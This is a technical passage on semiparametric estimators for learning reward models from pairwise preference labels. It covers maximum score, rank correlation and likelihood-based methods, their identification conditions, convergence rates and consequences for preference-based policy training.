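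The reason for these conditions is geometric. Each comparison is a point d in the space of feature differences, and the true weights θ* define a hyperplane through the origin, θ*·d = 0. Win rates are above one half on one side of it and below one half on the other. A rival weight vector defines another hyperplane, and the two hyperplanes enclose a pair of opposite wedges where the true weights and the rival disagree about which response is better. If a positive share of the comparisons falls inside the wedges, the rival gets a lower average score. When the rival is close to the true weights, the wedges are thin and may contain none of a finite set of points. If a feature varies continuously across the hyperplane, some comparisons fall in every wedge.

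If all the features are continuous, the range can be bounded, as Patra and colleagues assume. Comparison data have an advantage here, because shuffling the two responses makes the distribution of d symmetric around zero. If d has a positive density near zero, every wedge contains some comparisons between responses with nearly equal features, and these comparisons identify the direction of θ* even if no feature varies much.

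### Why the restriction concerns the median

Assuming instead that the noise has mean zero identifies nothing about θ, as Manski showed in 1988. For example, suppose A beats B 90% of the time, but a rival reward function scores B 1 unit above A. Let the noise in A's favour be 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so that its mean is 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. Annotators then perceive A as better by 1 unit 90% of the time, which gives the observed win rate. By making one of the two noise values extreme enough, we can reconcile any win rate strictly between 0 and 1 with any reward difference, so every weight vector is compatible with the data.

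The example also describes a population with different tastes. Nine people in ten prefer A by 1 unit, and the tenth prefers B by 19. The average difference favours B by 1 unit, but the median difference favours A. If the noise includes disagreement of this kind, maximum score recovers the order that majorities favour. For a developer who wants to maximise average reward across people, that order could be wrong for every pair.

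### The cube-root rate

Under the usual conditions, the error in a logistic regression coefficient shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). The maximum score estimator's error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/3). We can see why by returning to pairs in which one response has exactly one more correct fact. Let f be the density of the readability difference v near the crossing point, and let s₀ be the slope of the win rate there. Suppose the estimate of θ is off by δ.

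The error changes the predicted winner only for pairs within δ of the crossing point, which make up a share fδ of the data. Annotators are almost evenly divided on these pairs, with win rates within about s₀δ of one half, so each wrong prediction lowers the score only slightly. Integrating over the pairs gives an average loss in score of 2s₀fδ², which is quadratic in δ.

The estimator sees this loss through sampling noise. Only the pairs near the crossing point affect the difference in score between the estimate and the truth, but each of them changes by a full 2 points in one direction or the other. The standard deviation of the average difference is therefore about 2√(fδ/n). An error of size δ becomes detectable when the loss is about as large as the noise:

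2s₀fδ² ≈ 2√(fδ/n), which gives δ ≈ (s₀² f n)^(−1/3).

With a smooth objective, such as the logistic likelihood, moving the estimate by δ changes each comparison's contribution in proportion to δ. The noise is therefore proportional to δ/√n, and balancing it against δ² gives the usual n^(−1/2) rate.

Suppose v is spread evenly over 10 points and s₀ is 0.25, the slope of the logistic function at zero. The formula gives a typical error of about 0.25 points with 10,000 comparisons. Halving that takes 80,000 comparisons, and reducing it to a tenth takes 10 million. At the usual rate, these improvements would take 40,000 and 1 million. (The calculation gives the order of magnitude, not an exact standard error.)

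The formula also implies that the error is smaller when more pairs are drawn near the crossing point. If the developer already knows roughly where this is, and draws all 10,000 pairs from within one point of it, f rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the typical error falls to about 0.15. Selecting pairs this way can distort a logistic fit, but under the median restriction it doesn't change the target.

Kim and Pollard (1990), in *Cube Root Asymptotics*, made the argument rigorous for a class of estimators that includes maximum score. If θ̂ is the estimate, then n^(1/3)(θ̂ − θ*) converges in distribution to the location of the maximum of

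−½ t′Vt + G(t),

where V is the curvature of the average score at its peak, t′Vt is the corresponding quadratic form, and G is a Gaussian process with mean zero. The first term is the quadratic loss, and the second is the sampling noise. The limit is not a normal distribution, and the covariance of G depends on the distribution of the features near the hyperplane, so we can't compute a standard error in the usual way.

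### Measuring the uncertainty

When standard errors are hard to derive, statisticians often use the bootstrap. They draw n comparisons from the data with replacement, recompute the estimate, and repeat this many times to see how much the estimate varies. Patra and colleagues report that the bootstrap is inconsistent for maximum score, a result they credit to Abrevaya and Huang (2005). Even in a very large sample, the distribution of the bootstrap estimates does not match the true sampling distribution.

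Cattaneo and colleagues explain that the bootstrap fails because it treats the sample as if it were the population. The average score in the population is a smooth curve near its peak, whereas the score in the sample is a step function. At distances of about n^(−1/3) from the peak, the irregularities in the sample score are as large as the curvature that the bootstrap must reproduce, and more data do not remove them at that scale.

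They fix this by resampling as usual but changing the objective. In each bootstrap score, they replace the irregular sample average with a smooth quadratic, whose curvature they estimate from the data, and leave the resampled noise unchanged. They prove that the resulting distribution is correct in large samples if the curvature estimate is consistent.

Patra and colleagues change the resampling instead. They estimate a smooth density for the features and a smooth function for the win rate, then draw new features and labels from these. They also compare each new estimate with the maximiser of the smoothed average score rather than with the original estimate. In their simulations this method did better than the alternatives they tried, including the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws fewer observations than the sample contains and is sensitive to the number drawn. Smooth estimates of this kind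 need a small number of features, so they would not work for the 8,192 entries of a large model's internal representation. At that size, the curvature matrix of Cattaneo and colleagues would have more than 33 million distinct entries.

*The Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* and other later work modify the estimator itself, mostly building on an idea the econometrician Joel Horowitz published in 1992.

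### Smoothed maximum score

Horowitz replaced the step in Manski's objective with a smooth function K that rises from 0 to 1:

Σᵢ (2zᵢ − 1) · K(θ·dᵢ/h).

The bandwidth h controls the width of the step and shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Comparisons within about h of the hyperplane now contribute gradually. There are roughly nh of these, so the random error in θ is proportional to 1/√(nh). Smoothing also introduces a bias. If the win rate is sufficiently smooth, with s derivatives, and K is suitable, the bias is proportional to hˢ. The two errors balance when h is proportional to n^(−1/(2s+1)), and the total error is then proportional to

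n^(−s/(2s+1)).

With s = 1, the rate is again the cube-root rate, n^(−1/3). With s = 2, it is n^(−2/5), which *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020) reports when K is the normal distribution function. Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as many comparisons, rather than eight times as many. As s increases, the rate approaches n^(−1/2) but never reaches it.

Smoothed maximum score also has a normal distribution in large samples, after correction for bias, and the ordinary bootstrap works. But Patra and colleagues point out that it needs stronger assumptions, and that the standard bias corrections work poorly when the amount of noise differs between observations. This second problem matters because varying noise is the main reason to use maximum score.

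Gary Chamberlain proved in 1986 that the median restriction alone provides zero statistical information about θ, so no regular estimator can converge at the rate n^(−1/2). The intuition again comes from pairs near the hyperplane. Suppose another weight vector differs from the true one by δ. To make it fit, we only need to change the win rates so that they cross one half at its hyperplane. Win rates near the true hyperplane are already within about δ of one half, so changing them by about δ in a narrow band is enough.

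If the band has width b, each comparison gives evidence against the altered win rates proportional to δ²b. In an ordinary parametric model, the evidence is proportional to δ² with a fixed constant. Here we can make b as small as we like by making the noise change more abruptly, so no positive constant works. Requiring the win rate to have s bounded derivatives limits how abrupt the change can be, so b must be at least about δ^(1/s). At that minimum width, the total evidence from n comparisons is proportional to nδ^(2+1/s), which reaches a fixed level when δ is proportional to n^(−s/(2s+1)). This is Horowitz's rate, so the slow convergence comes from the weak assumption, not a poor choice of estimator.

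### Features with only a few values

When every feature is a count or a yes/no property, knowing which response wins more often usually leaves a range of possible weights. Suppose a correct fact is worth 1 and a clear example is worth t. Annotators compare three kinds of pairs, in which one response has an extra example and the other has zero, one or two extra facts. If t is 1.5, the response with the example wins more than half the time against zero or one fact and less than half the time against two. These results establish only that t is between 1 and 2. More labels for the same kinds of pairs would never narrow this range, but pairs with three examples against four facts would, because they would show whether t is above 4/3.

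Komarova (2013) described these ranges in general. Each kind of pair contributes one linear inequality or equation in the weights, so the identified set is a polyhedron, possibly without some of its boundary. *On Optimal Set Estimation for Partially Identified Binary Choice Models* (2023) notes that with only discrete features, the weights can remain unidentified even if the noise is independent of the features, so assuming a common link may not be enough to identify them.

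The estimate from a finite sample is also a set when the features are continuous, because a small enough change in θ doesn't change any sign. *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* (2019) notes that Manski defined the estimate as a set in 1985. When the weights are identified, the set shrinks to a point as the sample grows.

With discrete features, maximising the average score can discard the most informative part of the data. Suppose t = 1. When one example is compared against one fact, each side wins exactly half the time, and we can infer t = 1 from that win rate. But the maximum score objective gives this kind of pair zero weight in the population, because 2p(d) − 1 = 0, and the average score is the same for all values of t between 0 and 2.

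In a sample, the observed win rate for these pairs will usually be slightly above or below one half. The estimator returns the range from 1 to 2 if the rate is above one half and the range from 0 to 1 if it is below. Each happens about half the time, however large the sample. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2022), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, prove that the estimator in such cases converges to a random set instead of the identified set. If two kinds of pairs are tied and their feature differences are linearly independent, there are four possible regions, each with probability ¼ in the limit.

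Their remedy uses the randomness. If we drew many samples and computed the estimated range from each, including its endpoints, t = 1 would belong to every range, while any other value would belong to at most about half of them. Khan and colleagues therefore keep the values that belong to the estimated set in at least a share τ of samples, where τ is between ½ and 1. They prove that this random set quantile converges to the identified set, up to its boundary. In practice, they use bootstrap samples in place of the repeated samples, and the result can depend on the choice of τ. On Labour's results in the 2019 UK general election, the method gave a smaller, lower-dimensional set of weights than maximum score did.

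Near-ties cause similar trouble at realistic sample sizes, so the problem matters even if exact ties are rare in judgements of text. If the true win rate is 50.5%, the wrong response wins more often in over a third of samples of 1,000 comparisons. The random set quantile handles such cases by treating them as ties. Khan and colleagues show that if the true weights differ from a tie by a small enough multiple of 1/√n, the idealised version of their method still converges to the set for the exact tie. In the example, it would give t = 1 when the true t is slightly higher, whereas maximum score might return the whole range from 0 to 1.

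### Flexible reward functions

All the results about weights assume a linear reward with given features. A reward model that trains its representation can assign almost any pattern of scores, and Kallus argues that the median restriction is then too weak to identify the proportions. Under that restriction, two rewards are observationally equivalent if their differences always have the same sign. The proportions are therefore identified only if any two such rewards in the model class are positive multiples of each other, apart from a shift for each prompt. Flexible rewards generally fail this requirement, but linear rewards can meet it because changing the ratio between two weights changes the sign of the reward difference for some feature difference.

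Suppose three responses to a prompt have true rewards 0, 1 and 3. A network that can raise the middle score without affecting anything else could assign 0, 2 and 3 instead. Every pair keeps the same winner, but the ratio between the two gaps changes from 1:2 to 2:1. Kallus calls such a local change a "bump" and notes that standard nonparametric classes, which restrict only a function's smoothness, allow it. Under a common link, the change would usually show in the win rates, which would have to rise and fall with the gaps.

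Flexibility causes a second problem in finite samples, where most pairs have only one label. If the model can score every response separately and each response appears in only one comparison, maximising agreement reproduces the labels, including the wrong ones. The model must share information between similar responses even to learn the order.

A developer who knows only the order of the responses loses nothing with best-of-n sampling, but can lose a good deal of true reward with a policy that has a divergence budget. The responses A, B and C from earlier have a true gap ratio of 2.45. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and the budget is 0.177 nats. A reward that puts A only just above B, and both far above C, has the correct order, but the policy it produces divides most of its probability almost equally between A and B. That policy achieves about 63% of the improvement in true reward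 that is possible within the budget.

The loss can be larger when many prompts share the budget. In the example from Whitfill and Slocum, multiplying the trivial gaps but not the medical gap by a million does not change the sign of any gap. However, the policy would then use nearly all of its budget on the trivial prompts.

If the reward used for training orders the responses correctly, the optimal policy from Kallus's Theorem 1 has at least as high an average true reward as the reference policy on every prompt. In the optimal policy, the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) increases with the training reward, so when the order is correct it also increases with the true reward. The policy's gain in average true reward on a prompt equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between this ratio and the true reward. This covariance cannot be negative because the two quantities increase together. The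 same reasoning applies to a KL penalty with any coefficient β. The guarantee does not hold if a misspecified logistic fit reverses the order.

Kallus therefore still sees a use for maximum score in training language models. The policy would be optimal for some reward that agrees with the true one about which response is better, even if the two rewards differ in the relative sizes of the gaps between responses. Horowitz's smooth version can be optimized with gradient methods, although the objective is not convex and may be rough. The developer must also fix the scale of the scores, because doubling all of them has the same effect as halving the bandwidth.

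Replacing the step with the logistic loss gives the usual Bradley–Terry objective, as Kallus notes for direct preference optimisation, and the order can again be reversed. The case for maximum score is stronger for linear rewards because, under the identification conditions, the estimated proportions converge to the true ones at the rates above. Kallus's Theorem 2 then implies that the policy converges at least as fast.

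## Rank correlation: comparing one comparison with another

Maximum score uses only whether a win rate is above or below one half. Under the common-link assumption this wastes information, because a 90% win rate then implies a larger reward difference than a 60% one. *Non-parametric analysis of a generalized regression model* (Han, 1987) proposed an estimator that uses the ranking of win rates without knowing the link.

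### Ranking pairs of pairs

Let tᵢ be the reward difference in comparison i, which is θ·dᵢ if the reward is linear. The maximum rank correlation estimator chooses the reward that maximises

Σ_{i≠j} 1{zᵢ > zⱼ} · 1{tᵢ > tⱼ},

where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A term can count only if y₁ won comparison i and lost comparison j. The estimator therefore goes through every combination of a win and a loss, and counts how often the win has the higher index.

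*On Rank Estimators in Increasing Dimensions* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which each observation is a person who does or doesn't buy a refrigerator. In reward data, each observation is already a comparison of two responses, so the method ranks one pair of responses against another. The two pairs will usually come from different prompts.

A set of four comparisons shows the difference from maximum score.

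| Comparison | Label | Index under reward 1 | Index under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both rewards predict three wins and a loss, matching three of the four labels, so they tie under maximum score. The two wins and two losses in the labels form four win–loss pairs. Reward 1 orders three of them correctly and one incorrectly, because it puts comparison 3, a win, below comparison 2, a loss. Reward 2 orders all four correctly, so maximizing rank correlation selects it.

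Dividing the count by the number of win–loss pairs gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC). To draw this curve, one predicts a win whenever the index exceeds a threshold c and, as c varies, plots the share of wins predicted correctly against the share of losses predicted wrongly. The AUC is the probability that a random win has a higher index than a random loss, with ties counting half. Maximum score uses only the threshold c = 0.

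A second version applies if the link satisfies F(t) = 1 − F(−t). Let aᵢ be the index of comparison i with the winner placed first. Reversing the responses in comparison j turns its win into a loss with index −aⱼ, so the reward orders the two comparisons correctly when aᵢ + aⱼ > 0. Kallus recommends this version because it uses every combination of comparisons, about twice as many as the first. Pairing a comparison with its own reversal (i = j) reduces the condition to aᵢ > 0, which is the maximum score criterion.

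### Why the true index maximises the AUC

Take two comparisons with true indices t and t′ and win rates p = F(t) and p′ = F(t′). The labels are independent, so the first is a win and the second a loss with probability p(1 − p′), and the reverse happens with probability p′(1 − p). The difference is

p(1 − p′) − p′(1 − p) = p − p′.

On average, it is therefore better to rank the comparison with the higher win rate above the other. Under a common increasing link, the true index ranks all comparisons by win rate, so no other index can have a higher AUC. The course handout *Moment Maximal Inequalities for U-processes and Asymptotic Normality of Maximum Rank Correlation* gives this proof for linear indices.

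A rival index can match the maximum AUC only if, with probability one, it ranks comparisons with different win rates strictly in the order of those rates. The true index must then be a nondecreasing function of the rival, as Kallus proves for general indices. The argument with Cauchy's equation started from this relation. If the data are rich enough for that argument, maximising the AUC determines the proportions of a flexible reward as well as a linear one, whereas agreement on signs does not.

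### Identification conditions

For linear rewards, rank correlation has the same three conditions as maximum score: normalised weights, feature differences that don't all lie in a proper linear subspace, and a feature that varies continuously and widely. *Essays on the Econometric Theory of Rank Regressions* (Subbotin, 2008) shows that a limited range for that feature can be enough if comparisons with different values of the other features overlap on some interval of the index and the win rate rises on that interval.

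This overlap can be anywhere, but maximum score requires it to be around zero. In the earlier example, the readability difference ranged only from −1 to 1 and responses differed by at most one fact, so maximum score showed only that a fact was worth more than one point of readability. Suppose the true value is 1.5. A response with one more fact than its alternative but 0.8 points less readability has an index of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, so it wins exactly as often as a response with the same facts as its alternative and 0.7 points more readability. Rank correlation can use such matches to identify the value of a fact as 1.5.

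The extra thresholds can narrow the range of possible weights even when every feature takes only a few values. When annotators compared one clear example with zero, one or two facts, maximum score placed the example's value t between 1 and 2 facts. If the true value is 1.6, the example beats one fact more often than two facts beat the example. Rank correlation uses this difference to infer that t − 1 > 2 − t, which narrows the range to between 1.5 and 2.

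Rank correlation needs a common link, but that link need not equal one half at zero. If annotators favour the first response to the same degree in every comparison, Han's original version still works without shuffling, because a constant bias leaves the win rates in the same order. Maximum score and the version with mirror images would both need shuffling.

### From the cube root to the square root

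Sherman (1993), in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator*, proved that the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) and that the estimate is normally distributed in large samples. The objective is a step function, as in maximum score, but it responds quite differently to changes in the estimate.

An error of δ in the estimated value of a fact reverses the order of two comparisons only if their indices are within a distance proportional to δ. The share of such combinations in the data and the difference between the two win rates in each are both proportional to δ, so the average loss is proportional to δ², as it was for maximum score.

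The noise, however, is smaller than under maximum score. Under maximum score, an error of δ affects only comparisons with indices near zero, but it changes each one's contribution by the full 2 points. Under rank correlation, every comparison has others with nearby indices, so the error changes its order relative to a small share of the other comparisons, proportional to δ. Each comparison's average contribution changes roughly in proportion to δ, so the noise in the whole average is proportional to δ/√n, as with a smooth objective, and the usual n^(−1/2) rate follows.

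The proof makes this precise by isolating each comparison's average contribution. For a win, define τ as the probability that a new comparison is a loss with a lower index. For a loss, define it as the probability that a new comparison is a win with a higher index. Because the indices of new comparisons vary continuously, τ changes smoothly with the weights even though each individual term jumps. Sherman's decomposition writes the objective as its population average, plus an average of centred τ values, plus a remainder that is too small near the true weights to affect the limit. If θ now stands for the free weights after normalisation,

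√n(θ̂ − θ*) → N(0, V⁻¹ΔV⁻¹),

where V is half the average matrix of second derivatives of τ, and Δ is the covariance matrix of its first derivatives, both evaluated at the true weights. As Kallus puts it, each comparison serves as a threshold for the others, and averaging over many thresholds smooths out the step.

In the readability example, suppose the responses in every pair differ by one fact worth two points, the readability difference is spread evenly from −5 to 5, and annotators' choices follow a logistic link. With 10,000 comparisons, the variance formula in Subbotin's thesis then gives a standard error of about 0.033 for rank correlation, compared with the earlier rough figure of 0.25 for maximum score. Logistic regression, which has the correct link here, also has a standard error of about 0.033.

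### Measuring the uncertainty

Subbotin proves that the ordinary bootstrap works for this estimator, so the analyst need not estimate the derivatives in V and Δ. But in simulations with 200 observations and low noise, bootstrap tests at the 5% level rejected the true value between 25% and 34% of the time. With 1,000 observations, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 3.6%.

Large numbers of features cause more difficulty. Fan and colleagues let the number of free weights p grow with the sample size n and prove that the total error is proportional to √(p/n), which is the best possible rate. But their general theorem on the normal approximation requires n to grow faster than p⁵, whereas maximum likelihood in models such as logistic regression usually requires only that it grow faster than p². In their simulations, the approximation worsened quickly as they added parameters, so confidence intervals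 for thousands of neural-network features would be hard to justify.

### Why the estimator is not efficient

The semiparametric efficiency bound is the lowest large-sample variance that a regular estimator can achieve without knowing the link. Sherman found that rank correlation does not generally reach this bound for binary outcomes. The estimator counts every win–loss pair equally. If the number of comparisons near some index value doubles, the number of win–loss pairs among them roughly quadruples, but the information about the weights only doubles. Regions of the index with many comparisons therefore have too much influence on the estimate.

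Subbotin derives weights that correct this. For a comparison with index t, let

w(t) = F′(t) / [g(t) F(t)(1 − F(t))],

where g is the density of the index. Weighting each win–loss pair by the sum of its two w values achieves the bound under a common link, subject to regularity conditions. For a logistic link, F′ = F(1 − F), so w(t) = 1/g(t), and equal weights are already optimal if the index is spread evenly.

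The loss is often small in other cases too. Suppose the index is normally distributed, is independent of the other features, and varies little relative to the noise. Subbotin's formulas then imply that the unweighted estimator needs about 15% more comparisons for the same precision. Eliminating this loss would require estimating the density, the link and its slope, and choosing bandwidths, which the unweighted estimator doesn't need.

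### Computing the estimate

With 10,000 comparisons, half of them wins, there are 25 million win–loss pairs. Jason Abrevaya's algorithm evaluates the objective without checking every pair, in time proportional to n log n for n comparisons. Finding the maximum is harder because the objective has no useful gradient and many local peaks. Shin and Todorov (2020) note in *Exact Computation of Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* that a grid search is usually infeasible with more than two features.

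They introduce a variable for each ordered pair of comparisons and constrain it to be 1 when the first index is higher and 0 otherwise. The objective is linear in these variables, which makes the task a mixed integer program. A solver can discard whole groups of orderings once it has shown that none can beat the best solution found so far. The problem is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. If the solver stops early, it reports how far its best solution could be from the maximum.

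### What a logistic surrogate costs

None of this is practical for a neural reward model, which needs a smooth loss. A common choice for a win i and a loss j is

log(1 + exp(−(tᵢ − tⱼ))).

This loss brings back much of the logistic assumption. Suppose one of two comparisons is a win and the other a loss, and their win rates are p and p′. The odds that the first is the win are

[p/(1 − p)] / [p′/(1 − p′)].

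The average loss is therefore lowest when the difference between the two indices equals the difference between the log-odds of p and p′. If the link is logistic, the log-odds are the true reward differences. Otherwise, they are an increasing function of those differences, which would be enough if the model could score each comparison independently. But a reward model's differences must add up along a chain of responses, so it cannot match all the log-odds exactly. Like an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, it can again get the proportions between reward differences wrong.

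General results on surrogate losses still provide a guarantee, but a weak one. Kallus shows that if the average surrogate loss is ε above the lowest that any scoring function can achieve, the AUC can fall short by an amount of order √ε, and the index error can be of order ε^(1/4). Halving the bound on the index error requires cutting the excess loss by a factor of 16. If the reward model can't represent the log-odds, the excess may never reach zero. In Kallus's simulations, a ranking-based policy learner trained with this loss tolerated small departures from the logistic link but did worse as they grew.

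### Which noise rank correlation tolerates

Subbotin states the condition behind the estimator for two observations with outcomes Y₁ and Y₂. If Y₁ > Y₂ is more likely than Y₁ < Y₂, the first observation must have the higher true index. With labels of 0 and 1, the earlier calculation turns this into the requirement that t > t′ whenever the win rates satisfy p > p′. The win probability must therefore never fall as the index rises across all comparisons, and two comparisons with the same reward difference must have the same win rate.

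The noise can have any shape, and can even be larger for larger reward differences, as long as the win rate keeps rising. It cannot differ between prompts in a way that changes the order of the win rates. (Continuous ratings of how much better one response is would allow more. If symmetric noise is added to each rating, the difference between two ratings still has the right median when one is noisier.)

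The median restriction allows noise to differ between prompts, and maximizing rank correlation can then select the wrong reward. In one such case, a correct fact adds 3 units of reward and a clear example adds 2. Annotators' choices follow a logistic model on both prompts, but the noise is eight times as large on one, perhaps because its subject is unfamiliar. The data contain three kinds of comparison in equal numbers.

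| Prompt | Advantage of the better response | True gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | One more fact | 3 | 0.59 |
| Noisy | One more fact, one fewer example | 1 | 0.53 |
| Clean | One more example | 2 | 0.88 |

The better response wins more than half the time in every row, so the median restriction holds. The true reward has an AUC of 0.68. A rival reward that assigns 1 to a fact and 1.5 to an example has an AUC of 0.74, so choosing by rank correlation selects the rival, and more data would only make this choice more certain.

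The version with mirror images shows why. The sum aᵢ + aⱼ has the same sign as whichever term is larger in absolute value, so the label of the comparison with the larger assigned gap determines whether the pair counts as correct. The true reward assigns the largest gap to a noisy comparison, whose label is right 59% of the time, while the rival assigns it to the clean comparison, whose label is right 88% of the time. But the rival also reverses the comparison in the second row, even though annotators compare those responses directly and a majority favours the better one.

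The true reward agrees with 66.8% of the labels and the rival with 64.7%, so maximum score correctly ranks the true reward higher. However, maximum score can establish only that a fact is worth more than an example here.

An analyst who knows which characteristic governs the noise can match only observations that share it. *Estimation of Semiparametric Models* (Powell, 1994) describes pairwise methods that do this. In the example, ranking comparisons only against others from the same prompt is enough to recover the correct order. This requires several comparisons per prompt, because with only one, each comparison can be matched only with its own mirror image, and the objective becomes maximum score.

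## Estimators that learn the link along with the reward

Maximum rank correlation recovers the weights of a linear reward, up to scale, without estimating the link. Estimating the link as well lets a developer predict how often the better response will win, and sometimes gives more precise weights from the same comparisons. But plotting the win rate against the index requires the weights, and judging the weights seems to require the link. Most of the methods below try many sets of weights, fit a link to each, and keep the set that fits the labels best with its link.

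### Cosslett's estimator

In 1983 the econometrician Stephen Cosslett proposed choosing the weights θ and the link F together by maximum likelihood, with no restriction on F except that it never decreases. With dᵢ again the difference in features in comparison i, the objective is

Σᵢ [zᵢ log F(θ·dᵢ) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − F(θ·dᵢ))].

For a fixed θ, the best F is easy to find with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It sorts the comparisons by their index θ·dᵢ and starts with each label as its own estimate of the win rate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two into a block and gives the block the average of its labels. It repeats this until no estimate is higher than the next.

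| Position by index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted win rate | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The labels fall from 1 to 0 between positions 3 and 4 and again between positions 6 and 7, so each pair merges at 0.5. Position 5, at 1, is now higher than the block after it, so positions 5 to 7 merge at 2/3. The log-likelihood of the eight labels is then 2 log ½ + 2 log ⅔ + log ⅓ = −3.30.

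Suppose another candidate θ gives the same order but with the comparison in position 3 moved to the bottom. The labels are now 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The first four merge at 0.25, and the log-likelihood falls to −4.16, so Cosslett's estimator ranks the first candidate higher. Only the order of the indices affects the fit, so doubling θ leaves it unchanged. If the link should be symmetric, the analyst can add the mirror image of every comparison before sorting.

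The fitted win rates at the two ends are often exactly 0 or 1, as they are here. The fitted link then assigns probability zero to a new comparison with the opposite result, so it needs some adjustment before it can be used for prediction.

### Why the best-fitting weights may converge slowly

Cosslett proved that his estimator converges to the true weights. Groeneboom and Hendrickx (2016), in *Current status linear regression*, study the same likelihood in a medical setting, where a doctor learns only whether an event happened before an examination. They report that convergence at rate n^(−1/3) has been proved, but that it is an open question whether the estimator achieves n^(−1/2).

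The step-shaped link causes the trouble. For a fixed θ, the fitted link is off by about n^(−1/3), which changes the log-likelihood by about the square of that, n^(−2/3). An error of δ in the weights lowers the average log-likelihood in proportion to δ². If the n^(−2/3) disturbance varies irregularly with θ, it can outweigh that drop for any δ smaller than n^(−1/3). Nobody has shown that the disturbance has this effect, but Groeneboom and Hendrickx could not remove it from the proof.

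Their solution keeps the monotone link and drops the maximisation. They look for weights at which the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the features. Balabdaoui, Groeneboom and Hendrickx (2017) extend this idea to general single-index models in *Score estimation in the monotone single index model*. Writing F̂_θ for the monotone link fitted at θ, by least squares in their version, they solve

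Σᵢ (zᵢ − F̂_θ(θ·dᵢ)) dᵢ = 0

in every direction at right angles to θ. (Moving along θ itself only changes the scale.) The sum jumps as θ changes the order of the comparisons, so an exact solution may not exist, and they take a point where the sum changes sign.

An error of δ now changes the average in proportion to δ² instead of δ. The resulting disturbance of n^(−2/3) is smaller than the sampling noise, which is about n^(−1/2). With a million comparisons, these are 0.0001 and 0.001. The estimator therefore converges at the rate n^(−1/2) with no bandwidth to choose. Balabdaoui and colleagues' theorem requires the features to have a joint density that is bounded above and away from zero on a convex region, which excludes counts and yes/no features. The simple version of their estimator doesn't reach the lowest possible variance. A second version does, but it needs the slope of the link and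 therefore a bandwidth.

### Annotators with different weights

Gu and Koenker (2018), in *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients*, extend Cosslett's likelihood to people whose weights differ. Suppose annotators disagree about how many points of readability a correct fact is worth. Each comparison then divides the possible annotators into those who would choose y₁ and those who would choose y₀. The probability of the observed label is the share who would choose it, and maximum likelihood estimates the distribution of weights in the population.

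Letting the reward weights vary across people removes the common-link assumption, because the win rate no longer depends on a single index. The weights must be independent of the features, and the features must vary enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes. The computation also grows quickly with the number of comparisons. If only the noise and one weight vary, each comparison corresponds to a line in the plane of their possible values, and 10,000 lines can divide that plane into about 50 million polygons. Gu and Koenker use methods from computational geometry to list the polygons and keep only those consistent with more labels than any neighbouring polygon.

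### Ichimura's least squares

A smooth estimate of the link avoids the jumps. Let tⱼ = θ·dⱼ. A kernel estimate of the win rate at index t is a weighted average of the labels of comparisons with nearby indices:

ĝ_θ(t) = Σⱼ K((t − tⱼ)/h) zⱼ / Σⱼ K((t − tⱼ)/h),

where K is largest at zero and the bandwidth h sets how near is near. To predict the label of comparison i, the analyst leaves comparison i out of the sums. Otherwise a very small bandwidth would let every label predict itself.

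Ichimura (1991), in *Semiparametric Least Squares (SLS) and Weighted SLS Estimation of Single-Index Models*, chooses the θ that minimises

Σᵢ (zᵢ − ĝ_θ(θ·dᵢ))².

With unlimited data, the average squared error has two parts. One is the randomness of the labels, which is p(1 − p) at win rate p and is the same for every θ. The other is the variation in win rates among comparisons that θ treats as equal, which is zero at the true weights.

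Suppose a fact is worth two points of readability and choices are logistic. Under a candidate reward function in which a fact is worth only one point, an advantage of one fact and an advantage of one readability point have the same predicted win rate. Their true win rates are 88% and 73%, so a single prediction of about 81% is wrong for both. At the correct value, an advantage of one fact equals an advantage of two readability points, and both win 88% of the time.

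This argument doesn't require the link to be increasing, so the method would work even if the win rate rose and then fell with the index. But θ and −θ group the comparisons in the same way, so the objective is the same for a reward and its opposite. Kallus resolves this by checking on separate data whether the index is positively correlated with the labels.

Dropping monotonicity loses more information about the weights when every feature takes only a few values. Almost any θ then gives each distinct feature difference its own index, and an unrestricted link can match every win rate exactly, so the weights are almost completely unidentified. If the link had to be increasing, the order of the win rates would still narrow the weights to a range. Ichimura's estimator therefore needs a continuous feature. With one, and under regularity conditions, it converges at the rate n^(−1/2) and is normally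 distributed in large samples.

### The Klein–Spady estimator and the efficiency bound

Least squares gives every comparison the same weight, although labels are less noisy when win rates are near 0 or 1. Spady and Klein (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, put a kernel estimate of the link into the likelihood instead:

Σᵢ [zᵢ log ĝ_θ(θ·dᵢ) + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − ĝ_θ(θ·dᵢ))].

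Econometricians call this the Klein–Spady estimator. Unlike Cosslett's estimator, it uses a smooth link that need not be increasing. It converges at the rate n^(−1/2) and reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound, which maximum rank correlation generally does not reach. Cosslett (1987) derived this bound in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators*. Ichimura's method also reaches the bound with suitable weights.

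To see what ignorance of the link costs, start with a known link. Each comparison then contributes information

F′(t)² / [F(t)(1 − F(t))] · dd′,

where t is the true index and dd′ is the matrix of products of the feature differences. With an unknown link, d − E[d | t] replaces d. A change in the weights shifts the indices, and the part of the shift that depends only on t looks exactly like a change in the link. Only the variation in features among comparisons with the same index tells the two apart.

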